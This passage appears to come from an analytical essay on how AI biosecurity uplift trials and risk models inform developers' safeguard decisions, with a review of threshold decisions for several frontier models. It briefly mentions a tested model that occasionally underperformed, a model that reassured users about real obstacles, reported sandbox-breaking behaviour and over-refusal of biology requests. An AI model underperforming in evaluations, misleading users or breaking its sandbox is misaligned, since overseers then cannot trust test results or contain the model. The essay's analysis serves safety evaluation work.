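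The standard assesses reporting, so a developer could apparently earn full credit on this point by admitting that it registered nothing. That would still be better than not mentioning registration, because readers would know how much weight to give the result.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional developer that raises its risk level if a model meets at least three of five conditions, one of which is novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points. How well such a rule works depends heavily on the power of the individual tests. If a dangerous model has an 80% chance of meeting each condition, independently, it meets three or more 94% of the time. If the tests are underpowered and the chance is only 30% for each, it does so 16% of the time, so the combined rule is less likely to detect the danger than any one test alone. The 30-point condition is also demanding. If 10%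 of novices in the control group succeeded, a model that tripled that rate would not meet the condition, because the uplift would be only 20 points.

The first version of STREAM scores only benchmarks and, as Kelly and colleagues point out, excludes randomised trials, although an appendix offers preliminary guidance on uplift studies. But a developer's overall conclusion about risk often rests partly on a trial, and the requirement to state what would have changed that conclusion applies equally to trials. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the standard with three developers' reports from spring 2025, which were all written before the standard existed. According to Gupta and colleagues, none of the reports satisfied the criteria.

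For a trial with many outcomes, a useful registration would cover at least the following:

- the primary outcome, or the formula that combines several outcomes into one
- the number of tests and the correction, if a single significant result can trigger a finding
- the margin for each outcome, and whether the developer must rule out uplift on all of them to clear the model
- what the developer will do if the results are inconclusive

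Registering a rule doesn't make it a good one. Amazon's rule would be no better at detecting help with a single stage if it had been registered. But outsiders can calculate a registered rule's power before the trial begins, while researchers can still recruit more people or drop unimportant outcomes. Researchers also change plans for good reasons, as when Hong and colleagues discovered that they had given participants too little material. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to revise its interpretation after registering it, as long as the developer acknowledges the change.

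## Estimating real-world risk from a measured effect

Even a trial that follows its registered plan perfectly measures only how volunteers did on a stand-in task. To say anything about attacks, researchers need a risk model. In its simplest form this is a single multiplication:

expected harm per year = *N* × *p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₖ* × *H*

| Term | Meaning | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
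| *N* | People who try in a year | Judgement, with few past cases to guide it |
| *p* for the tested steps | Chance of passing each step, for someone who has passed the earlier ones | The trial, with adjustments |
| *p* for the untested steps | The same, for steps such as obtaining materials or avoiding the police | Judgement |
| *H* | Average harm if every step succeeds | Judgement and past disasters |

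Suppose two people a year attempt an attack, 6.6% of them complete the laboratory steps (the control arm's completion rate in the Active Site trial), 1% of those get through everything else, and a completed attack kills 100,000 people. The expected harm is 2 × 0.066 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 132 deaths a year. If an AI system doubles the success rate at the laboratory steps, the expected harm rises to 264. But the 1% is a guess. If the true figure is 0.1%, the estimates fall to about 13 and 26, so a tenfold error in the guess changes the result more than the AI system's uplift does.

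The ratio between the two results is 2 either way, because terms that AI doesn't change cancel out. A trial can therefore support a claim about relative risk with fewer assumptions than a claim about the number of deaths would need. A developer weighing safeguards against their drawbacks still needs the absolute number, since doubling a negligible risk may not justify extensive safeguards.

### Multiplying a ratio through several steps

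Hong and colleagues estimated in their pooled analysis that AI made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose the same ratio applied independently to every step of an attack:

| Steps | Lower end | Central estimate | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.42 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 2.9 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 5.8 | 123 |

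With five steps, the same data fit both an AI model that cuts an attacker's chances by more than three quarters and one that multiplies them by 123. The range is this wide because the calculation assumes the same unknown ratio for every step, so any error in it is repeated five times. If each step had its own ratio and the errors were unrelated, the errors would partly cancel, and the attacker's chances would be multiplied by between about 1.3 and 22.

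The larger increases are impossible for many tasks, because no probability can exceed 1. AI can raise the success rate on a step 2.62-fold only if at most 38% of people pass it unaided, and a 123-fold increase for the whole sequence requires an unaided success rate below about 0.8%. If novices already pass each of five steps 80% of the time, perfect help would only triple their overall success rate, from 33% to 100%.

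A bottleneck can also keep the overall ratio near 1. Suppose novices pass four steps 95% of the time and the fifth 1% of the time, and AI can't help with the fifth. Even if AI raises the success rate on each of the first four steps to 100%, overall success rises only from 0.81% to 1%, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio is small because novices already passed those four steps almost every time. If those steps were hard too, and AI raised the success rate on each 1.42-fold, the overall chance of success would quadruple even with no improvement on the fifth.

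The trial offers some evidence against simple compounding. Multiplying 1.42 across the three core tasks would give 2.9, but Hong and colleagues' model estimates only 1.32 for the three together. One likely reason is that people who finish all three tasks tend to be capable and would often have passed each one anyway. However, the interval for that estimate runs from 0.69 to 2.35, and a real attack has steps that nobody tested.

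### Tasks, steps and routes that a trial leaves out

If a proxy task is easier than the real one, a trial probably overstates how much AI would help an attacker. Ho and Berg cite this as one reason even laboratory trials may overestimate uplift. Written tasks are less realistic than laboratory work, and they seem to show larger effects. Novices with AI were about 3.5 times as accurate as controls on Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks, whereas Hong and colleagues found no significant effect in the laboratory.

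A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), infers from these two studies that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in their participants, models and scoring.

Hong and colleagues didn't test whether participants could obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They also simplified the cloning task and didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The resulting bias depends on the effect measure. Suppose AI raises success on the tested steps from 10% to 20%, and one in ten of the people who succeed can also complete the omitted steps, with or without AI. Overall success then rises from 1% to 2%. The ratio measured in the trial is correct, but the measured risk difference is 10 percentage points when the real difference is 1.

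If AI also raises success on the omitted steps, from 10% to 15%, overall success rises from 1% to 3%, so the trial understates the ratio. Ho and Berg add that quite a few people may already have access to an equipped laboratory, so setting one up isn't an obstacle for everyone.

A trial usually tests only one route to a weapon. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 1% success rate, and AI raises the rate on one of them to 5%. An attacker who finds that route becomes five times as likely to succeed, but a trial of one route chosen at random would miss the effect four times out of five.

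### How attackers differ from volunteers

Participants in the Active Site trial had eight weeks, hourly pay and a completion bonus. The rules barred them from studying the tasks at home or asking anyone for advice. A real attacker could work for years and get advice from anyone. Ho and Berg expect researchers to underestimate uplift because trials are short and participants are less motivated than real attackers.

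Repeated attempts may increase the risk difference while reducing the risk ratio. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time without AI and 4% with it. After 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64% without AI and 87% with it. The difference grows from 2 percentage points to 23, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4, because persistence partly makes up for the lack of help.

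Volunteers' inexperience with AI probably makes trials understate uplift, and the bias may grow after a model's release as people learn to use it. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the assisted arm never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped with troubleshooting. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought a person who had never used generative AI would show little uplift but might succeed after six months of practice. According to METR, outsiders may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Most of McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees thought participants in tests of a model's maximum capability should have AI training or experience.

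Hong and colleagues' data don't clearly support this. Participants who used the models more heavily weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.39 and a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73. But that interval includes a large benefit, and heavy use isn't the same as skilled use. Struggling participants may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. Some of McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees worried about participants who rely on AI too much.

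The average effect can be modest even when AI helps a few people enormously. Suppose everyone starts with the same chance of success. A trial would find a ratio of about 1.45 whether AI raised everyone's chance by 45% or multiplied the chances of 5% of people by ten and did nothing for the rest. The difference matters even more over several steps. If AI multiplies the chance of success at every step by 5.2 for one person in ten and helps nobody else, the average ratio at each step is 1.42. Over three steps, the average ratio is 0.9 + 0.1 × 5.2³ ≈ 15, compared with 2.9 if everyone gained equally. This case is extreme and requires steps that fewer than one person in five can pass unaided, but it shows that ignoring differences between people can lead to underestimating risk.

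Hong and colleagues checked whether the effect depended on nonverbal reasoning, biology experience or experience with AI, and found no significant differences. They could check this only for cell culture, because too few people completed the other tasks. Subgroup comparisons also have little statistical power, because detecting a difference between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

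All the participants were novices, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, experts' accuracy rose more than students' did. A trial of novices therefore probably understates how much AI helps trained people, although someone who can already do the work has less to gain. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define.

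### How many people would try

A trial can't measure *N*, the number of attackers, because everyone in it has agreed to try. AI could increase *N* by making an attack look feasible to people who would otherwise never have considered one. Ignoring this increase understates the risk, unless AI mainly leads attackers to abandon simpler methods that would have worked.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts numbers on all of these terms. Luca Righetti, who later co-wrote the Active Site trial paper, considers one scenario, in which an individual or very small group causes an epidemic. His model has six parameters:

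- how many people there are of a given type
- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- what share would fail because someone caught or stopped them
- what share would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic, which he puts at about 20%
- the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million

A laboratory uplift trial directly informs only the second of these. Righetti's main scenario is a future AI system that helps with both laboratory work and planning, without further safeguards:

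| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus: today | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make the virus: with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, per million able to: today | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try each year, per million able to: with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

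Righetti ties the scenario to a trial in which the graduates' success rate rises by 10 percentage points, matching the rise from 1% to 11% in the table. He extrapolates the changes for the other two groups. He also assumes that AI doubles the rate at which capable people without PhDs try. Without that assumption, which no trial could check, the final probability would be about 0.6% instead of 1.0%.

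The results of Hong and colleagues' trial are hard to apply to this model. The 95% interval for the risk difference had an upper limit of 7 percentage points, so by that measure the mid-2025 models fell short of Righetti's scenario, in which graduates gain 10 points. But that gain is an elevenfold increase in his model, whereas the trial's control arm already had a 6.6% success rate. If ratios carry over better than differences, the relevant possibility is a doubling of the success rate, which the trial couldn't rule out. If AI doubled the share of each group able to make the virus and changed nothing else, the annual risk would rise from 0.15% to 0.3%.

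A more precise trial would hardly narrow the estimate of absolute risk. The top of Righetti's range for the present risk is 70 times the bottom. If AI multiplied that risk by 1.42, with all the uncertainty in Hong and colleagues' interval, the top would be about 80 times the bottom. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the other parameters, particularly how many people would try.

The central figures for deaths appear to be medians, but comparing expected harm with the cost of safeguards requires the mean. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by large factors, the mean would be about four times the median.

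Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% rising to 0.6%. Their agreement with Righetti's estimates is somewhat reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because they were reviewing those estimates when they gave their own.

### Expert forecasts

Instead of estimating each term, researchers can ask people for the final probability directly. The largest such study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The institute's short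 summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, specifies that these estimates are for 2028.

Parry and colleagues asked a similar question of the people who had forecast the Active Site result. They asked how likely it was that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, deliberately or accidentally, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more.

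Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The range of answers narrowed considerably, but respondents had seen each other's forecasts by then, so conformity may explain some of the narrowing.

| Estimate | Starting annual risk | Risk under the condition | Condition |
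|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | AI helps with laboratory work and planning |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | The same |
| Experts in the institute's 2025 study | 0.3% | 1.5% | AI reaches several hypothetical capabilities |
| Parry and colleagues' forecasters | 0.3% | 0.7% | A repeat trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without |

Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought that a fivefold effect in the laboratory would only slightly more than double the risk of an outbreak. For a trial with 50% success, ten times the rate in the low-success scenario, their median estimate of the risk was 1.3%, about four times the original. Both answers fit a simple model in which about a third of the risk rises in proportion to novices' success and the rest doesn't change, which is reasonable because the risk includes laboratory accidents and attacks by experts. Under this model, a ratio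 of 1.42 would raise the risk from 0.3% to about 0.34%, though medians from many people needn't follow any single model.

The 2025 study shows the danger of basing a forecast on a test score. METR reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, a result close to one of the study's hypothetical capabilities. Yet the laboratory trial that summer found no significant effect on completion, and forecasters who learned this lowered their estimates. The fivefold increase experts forecast for the hypothetical capabilities may therefore have been too high for novices using the models of the time.

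It will take a long time to learn from experience which forecasters are right. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and still 86% if it is 1.5%. Past plots also help little, since none of Gupta and colleagues' 89 biological cases had 100 or more casualties. The forecasts are best treated as a record of what informed people believe and a way to find which assumptions they disagree about.

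### How quickly trial results age

Safety decisions concern how people will use a model after its release, but a trial measures how people used it on particular dates. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often conflate how well people can use AI for a task today with how well they would do a few years after launch, once they had learned to use it better. Another pointed out that if researchers repeated a study with the same people six months later, those people would be more familiar with AI and would perform differently.

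The AI system may also change during the study. A practitioner running a cybersecurity study found that a model began refusing more requests after an unannounced update, and the version used to plan the study was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues distinguish two cases. If some participants have a different version from others at the same time, the comparison between the arms is confounded. If everyone in the assisted arm switches together, the comparison may stay fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. Hong and colleagues' trial is an example of the second case, since the assisted arm gained GPT-5 for roughly the last 12 of 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five.

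Practitioners want developers to guarantee fixed model versions for the length of a study. This would make results easier to interpret, but it wouldn't keep them current. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025. Only one worked at an AI company, so developers may see these problems differently.

No public laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with a 2026 model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, from September 2026, still cites the mid-2025 trial as its evidence on novices in the laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a newer trial in cybersecurity, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in which 157 participants attempted challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. By October 2026, even the newest model that trial could have included was about nine months old.

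Some of the 2025 laboratory results should stay valid longer than others. The control arm's success rate depends mainly on how hard the tasks are for people with a search engine, which changes slowly, though search results increasingly contain AI-written text. A finding of substantial uplift would also stay valid reasonably well, because newer models with their safeguards off would probably help at least as much. An upper limit on uplift goes out of date much faster, since it applies only to the models that participants used.

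An upper limit on the measured effect could quickly become obsolete, as the cloning task shows. The models' advice on cloning was often wrong, and only 16% of the assisted arm succeeded. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific systems make significantly fewer errors in such analysis. If a better model removed cloning as an obstacle and changed nothing else, the share of the assisted arm completing all three core tasks could rise from 5% to at most 18%, because only 18% succeeded at virus production. At 18%, the rate would be about 2.8 times the control rate, above the trial interval's upper end of 2.62.

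Other obstacles may last longer. Both arms rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques better by watching them. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected slow progress, with 7% of assisted novices succeeding in a repeat of the study in 2026 and 11% in 2030. But Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. In Anthropic's written virology trials, the average number of critical failures fell by about a third between February and April 2026. Different people took part each time, and writing a protocol isn't laboratory work, but the drop is a reason not to assume that the 2025 limit still holds.

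METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check whether quicker tests, such as benchmarks, predict uplift. Developers could then rely on the quicker tests for releases between trials. Six months is a long time at the current pace of releases, and each trial, with 150 people, would leave the same wide intervals unless more participants succeeded. METR limits the proposal to releases that a developer can largely reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it still controls, so it excludes open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

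## Deciding whether the threshold is crossed

A developer has to choose its safeguards even if the trial was inconclusive and the forecasters disagree. It can base that choice on the same comparison of consequences that supports the presumption of hazard.

### The cost of each mistake

Let *q* be the probability that a model's uplift exceeds the margin, *C_false* the cost of a false alarm (needless safeguards) and *C_miss* the cost of a miss (a dangerous model without safeguards). In these terms, the earlier rule is to add safeguards when

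*q* > *C_false* / (*C_false* + *C_miss*).

The cut-off depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. *C_miss* should include only harm that the safeguards would have prevented, so it is half as large for safeguards that stop half of all attackers as for perfect ones.

*q* can come from Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task, a risk ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). On the logarithmic scale, a normal distribution with mean ln 1.42 ≈ 0.35 and standard deviation 0.32 fits these numbers well.

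| Margin | Probability that uplift exceeds it | Safeguards are worthwhile if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 43% | 1.3 false alarms |
| Twofold | 14% | 6 false alarms |
| 2.8-fold | 1.8% | 56 false alarms |

With a cost ratio of 20, safeguards are warranted at a twofold margin but not at a 2.8-fold margin. The estimate for the whole core sequence leads to the same decisions, with probabilities of about 9% and 0.8%.

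These probabilities describe volunteers using mid-2025 models on laboratory tasks. Suppose we are 95% sure that the ratio for real attackers is within a factor of two of the trial's ratio, in either direction. Then the probability of exceeding a twofold margin rises to 24%, and that of exceeding a 2.8-fold margin to 8%, so the rule now calls for safeguards at both margins. A developer that applies the rule to a trial's probability without this adjustment assumes that the ratio for attackers is exactly the trial's ratio, and so is too confident that a large effect is absent.

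The rule also assumes that harm jumps at the margin, so that a ratio of 1.9 does no harm and a ratio of 2.1 does severe harm. If harm instead grows in proportion to the ratio, the developer doesn't need a margin. The mean ratio in the bell-curve estimate is about 1.5. If attackers without the model would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, the model adds about 500, and safeguards that prevent half of those added deaths save about 250 lives a year. A developer can compare that number with the cost of the safeguards, but the calculation requires an estimate of absolute risk, and those estimates vary enormously.

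### Can anyone put numbers on this?

Critics of this approach can say that both the costs and the starting probabilities are subjective, so a developer can pick whichever ones give the answer it wants. The starting probabilities certainly matter. Suppose three analysts treat the pooled estimate as new data and combine it with different starting views:

| Starting view of the risk ratio | Probability above 2 | Probability above 2.8 |
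|---|---|---|
| Every value equally plausible on the logarithmic scale | 14% | 1.8% |
| 95% sure it is between 0.5 and 2 | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| 95% sure it is between 1 and 4 | 22% | 1.4% |

With a twofold margin and a cost ratio of 20, the sceptic in the second row would omit the safeguards and the other two analysts would add them. The third view is close to what informed people believed before the trial, since the forecasters' median predictions implied a ratio of 2.25.

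A fixed significance level also implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If every value of the effect starts out equally plausible on the logarithmic scale, a rule-out test at the 5% level clears a model when the probability that the effect exceeds the margin is below 5%. That is the right rule if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At the 2.5% level, the ratio is 39.

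A developer that adds safeguards only after a significant superiority test is using a very different ratio. It waits until the probability of any uplift is above 95%, which makes sense only if adding a needless safeguard is 19 times as bad as leaving a model that helps attackers without one. At Kelly and colleagues' stricter level of 0.005, the needless safeguard would have to be 199 times as bad. Few people would openly defend either ratio, but a developer can adopt the first without noticing by using the usual 5% level.

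The break-even ratios in the last column of the first table make it easier to discuss how bad each error would be. People can judge whether missing a dangerous model is more than six times as bad as needlessly blocking some biology questions without putting a dollar value on a pandemic. If they disagree, they can at least identify whether they disagree about the harm from errors, the margin or the evidence.

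False alarms also do harm, though, because safeguards that slow down vaccine research lead to deaths as well as annoyed customers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic reduced false positives in August 2026 by making Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further cut of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic maintains that the newer safeguards are as robust as the older ones.

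If that is true, the case for using safeguards gets stronger. If the cost of a false alarm is proportional to the number of blocked requests, an 85% cut would raise a cost ratio of 20 to 133 and lower the cut-off from 4.8% to about 0.7%. Safeguards would be worthwhile even with a 2.8-fold margin. This assumption favors safeguards, because the remaining blocks fall on virologists and toxicologists, who may lose the most from them.

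Exempting vetted users reduces the burden further. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

A harder problem is that most of the harm from a miss falls on people outside the company, whereas blocked customers complain to the developer and may leave. If a developer counts only a tenth of the harm from a miss, a true cost ratio of 20 becomes 2 and its cut-off rises to 33%. It would then leave the safeguards off at a probability of 14%, sincerely believing that it had weighed both harms. This is a good reason for a regulator or another outsider to choose the ratio, as the FDA chose the margins for diabetes drugs.

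### Testing one model after another

A significance level limits the error rate of a single test, but developers keep releasing new models to test. Anthropic assessed at least five against its biological thresholds between June and November 2026. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of models tested, just as it grows with the number of outcomes in one trial. For ten independent tests of harmless models at the 5% level, it is about 40%.

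Rule-out tests have the opposite problem. If ten models each have uplift exactly at the margin, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. A developer could keep that chance at 5% by testing each model at a level of 0.5%, but each trial would need nearly 90% more participants. A repeat of the Active Site trial would need about 680 people per arm to rule out a doubling, instead of 360.

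Whether this is worth the money depends on how long a mistake lasts. A developer that wrongly clears a model can restore the safeguards if the model fails the next test, as long as it hosts the model itself and hasn't published the weights. False alarms can also last a long time, because a developer that has treated one model as dangerous will usually treat its more capable successors the same way.

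Retesting the same model is worse than testing a new one, because a dangerous model will eventually pass if the developer can keep repeating a failed rule-out test. All the attempts have to count, and the simplest way to ensure this is to pool their results into one estimate.

Researchers can also raise the false-alarm rate by repeatedly checking a trial that is still running. Ten evenly spaced checks, each at a two-sided level of 5%, give a false-alarm rate of about 19%. This is lower than the 40% for ten independent tests because each check reuses the earlier data. A "continuous" trial of the kind METR suggests would need stricter levels for the early checks.

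### What developers presumed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published a cost ratio or a probability for their decisions about biological thresholds, but those decisions show which hypothesis they presumed true when the evidence was unclear.

| Decision | Presumption | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Above the threshold for helping novices | Planning trial, virology tasks, expert testing | Stronger safeguards |
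| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Below that threshold | The same kinds of test, with lower scores | Existing safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Above OpenAI's High threshold | No definitive evidence that it helped novices | Stronger safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and known weapons, September 2026 | Above the threshold | Earlier models' status, automated tests | Stronger safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons, September 2026 | Below the threshold | Expert ratings, a team exercise, automated tests | "Not crossed", but with extra restrictions |

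Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections that includes classifiers to block harmful biology answers and security measures against theft of the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic hadn't determined that the model needed these protections, but couldn't rule it out. After releasing the previous model, the company had decided to apply them to its next most advanced one even if tests hadn't yet shown they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to improve them through use.

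So Anthropic presumed hazard before the results came in. The planning trial's ratio of 2.53, against a limit of 2.8, gave the company no good reason to abandon that presumption. Anthropic also kept the option of returning to the ordinary protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Anthropic treated Sonnet 4 differently. It had given Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 two long virology tasks to do on their own. A score below 50% would rule out the capability, a score above 80% would rule it in, and anything between would require more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64%, both in the range that required more evaluation, but Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold.

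Deloitte's experts provided further support for that conclusion, finding Sonnet 4 similar to the previous model and clearly weaker than Opus 4. But the planning trial had used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one. In effect, Anthropic asked whether the tests could rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, and whether they could show that Sonnet 4 was. This may be sensible for models with different prior probabilities of being dangerous, but it meant that a middle-zone score led to opposite presumptions about the two models, and a reader could easily miss the difference.

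OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under a presumption of safety, that lack of evidence would have allowed OpenAI to release the system without those safeguards.

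Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the new policy puts less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on the overall level of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports covering all its models, and if a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic has to discuss how that changes the latest report. This approach suits cases where tests are inconclusive, but it also makes decisions harder to check, because a conclusion that overall risk is low can rest on weak capabilities, strong safeguards or both, and a reader has to find out which.

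### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic's current policy calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. Anthropic acknowledged in September that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 crossed CB-1. The company had conservatively treated earlier, weaker models as having the capability, so it did the same for Mythos 5.1.

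The automated tests support that choice. Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87% on the two long virology tasks, and 58% on image-based virology questions, where experts averaged 22%. In 2025 Anthropic would have taken a score above 80% on the virology tasks to rule the capability in. It now calls 80% a "benchmark of notable capability" and concludes only that the model "may" cross CB-1, although the scoring method may have changed too.

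Anthropic applies the safeguards either way, but the difference could matter if it later wanted to remove them, because a presumption is easier to withdraw than a finding. Anthropic takes the same approach to Claude Opus 5, which it treats as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released with the same chemical and biological protections.

The burden of proof is reversed for CB-2, the threshold that requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists. In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 didn't cross it, but found this much less clear than for earlier models and said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

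In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 from several kinds of evidence:

- Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median was 2. Of three chemists, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3, and one gave it 0. No expert has given any model a 4.
- Five biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, spent 16 hours on a defensive problem in agriculture. The two teams with relevant specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart.
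- In a sequence-design test that 57 skilled people had also taken, the model's average beat at least three quarters of them.
- In open-ended work, the model had few new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that took expertise to catch.

The team exercise is the closest of these to the question in the policy, and its result is rather worrying. Anthropic agrees with its partner's view that generalists largely overcame the expertise gap in this scenario. But five teams are too few to show whether specialists still have an advantage. Two of the five were specialist teams, and there are ten ways to choose two teams from five, so even if both specialist teams had beaten every generalist team, a rank test would have given a one-sided p-value of 0.10.

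The expert ratings are also imprecise. If none of ten experts gives a model a 4, the data are still consistent with up to 26% of all such experts giving it one. The biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5, although Mythos 5.1 did better on some automated tests. Either the improvements don't matter to experts or there were too few ratings to detect them.

The best evidence for Anthropic's conclusion is the pattern of mistakes. The model gave optimistic plans, reassured users about real obstacles, and revised its advice only when challenged. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught the errors, while others kept working from them. A world-leading specialist wouldn't need users to catch such mistakes, so these failures are directly relevant to the definition of CB-2. But Anthropic did much of this testing on an earlier version of the model with safeguards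 removed, and that version still occasionally refused or underperformed. The company doesn't think this changed the conclusion, but the refusals and underperformance can only have made the model look weaker.

Anthropic still restricted access to advanced biology capabilities, as it had for Mythos 5. In terms of the decision rule, *q* was too low to conclude that the model had crossed CB-2 but high enough to justify some of the safeguards.

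A decision to add safeguards helps only if they are running. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its biological classifiers had not covered exchanges with contractors for 11 months. It downgraded its February verdict as a result. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous users, but no trial, however large, would have detected this failure.

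### Outside reviews of the CB-2 decisions

Independent reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably doesn't cross CB-2, but they objected that Anthropic's decision depended heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. They also found no sign that anyone outside the company had checked the chemical and biological assessment before release.

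The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. In the sequence-design test, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computer time and a limited amount of text. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times as many resources as the model. Anthropic could easily address this by rerunning the test with higher limits and publishing how the score changes.

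The criticism about outsiders is partly unfair, since an outside partner helped run the team exercise and independent experts graded it. But grading one exercise is different from checking the overall verdict, which also relied on evidence Anthropic didn't publish. For Mythos 5.2 in November, Help Net Security names three outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, but doesn't specify which of them examined biology.

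Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees but asks what result would have changed the company's mind. Graders estimated that reproducing teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a margin, nobody can say whether 30 days or a feasibility score of 5 would have crossed the threshold.

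The same review includes an example of a numerical threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated AI research is whether AI doubles the pace of progress. The estimate that thezvi quotes is a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model gave 2 or more. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 itself was below the threshold.

If we treat the refits as giving roughly a 32% probability that the threshold is crossed, adding safeguards is worthwhile whenever a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. "Below 2" fairly describes the best estimate, but it is a poor basis for a decision if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold after all, because the policy also counts acceleration it expects from future models.

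### Warning levels below the threshold

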